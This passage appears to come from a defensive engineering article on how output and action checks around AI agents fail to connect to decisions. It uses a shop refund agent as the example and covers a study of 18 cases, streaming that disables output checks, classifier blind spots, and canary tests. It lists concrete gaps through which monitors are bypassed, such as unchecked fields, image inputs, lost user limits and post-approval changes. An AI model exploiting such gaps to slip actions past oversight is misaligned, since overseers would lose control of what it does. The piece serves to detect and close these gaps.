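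Liao found four points at which the connection broke. Applied to the refund agent, they could look like this:

| What breaks | Possible result in the shop |
|---|---|
| The evidence is in a different field | A new version stores the refund amount elsewhere, and the check finds no amount to object to |
| The finding doesn't reach the decision | The check flags an insulting email, and the harness sends it |
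| The check reads the wrong description | The model's text mentions an order look-up, but the attached tool call is a refund |
| A new kind of input goes around the check | A customer sends a photo of a letter, and the check reads only typed text |

The study confirmed 18 cases in 11 projects. In 14 of the cases, the fault affected a decision such as blocking or redirecting an action. Liao searched public repairs for cases that could be reproduced reliably, so the counts don't show how common such faults are.

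The 18 cases also don't show that software updates broke working checks, because each compares a faulty version with the repaired one and none includes an earlier version in which the check worked. In eight of the cases, the software had gained a new format or feature that the existing check didn't cover, so developers who add a feature shouldn't assume that the old checks apply to it.

TrueFoundry documents that its checks on a model's output don't run on streamed responses, because they need the complete text. A developer who turned on streaming to detect dead connections sooner would also disable the output checks. Setting them to Enforce wouldn't help, because they never run and so can't report an error.

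Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and most tool calls but not the tools' results, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it directly. A similar check in the shop would receive a request to refund $85 without the order record that gives the lamp's price, so the shop should compare the refund with the price in code. The classifier can also lose a limit that the user stated in conversation if compaction removes the message.

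A verdict can also become invalid after the check has given it. Suppose the classifier approves a refund of $85, and another part of the harness then converts the amount into a different currency. The approval no longer covers the call that is about to run. If a customer's own code changes an action after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can block the action and let the model resubmit it for a new review.

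To detect a broken connection, Liao uses a test the paper calls a canary contract. The tester puts a harmless, recognizable piece of forbidden content only in the place that has changed, then verifies separately whether the check detects it and whether the software acts on the finding. In the NeMo example, a test of the detector alone would have passed.

The shop could run such a test before every update by requesting a $201 refund without manager approval, using a dummy payment service. It could repeat the test every hour in production, with a test account that can't pay out real money. If the harness lets the refund through, that would trigger an alarm and a hold on further refunds. The hourly test would also reveal an expired key behind a fail-open check within an hour instead of weeks. Each test covers only the route it takes, so a refund that passes through a subagent or a new payment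 tool needs its own test.
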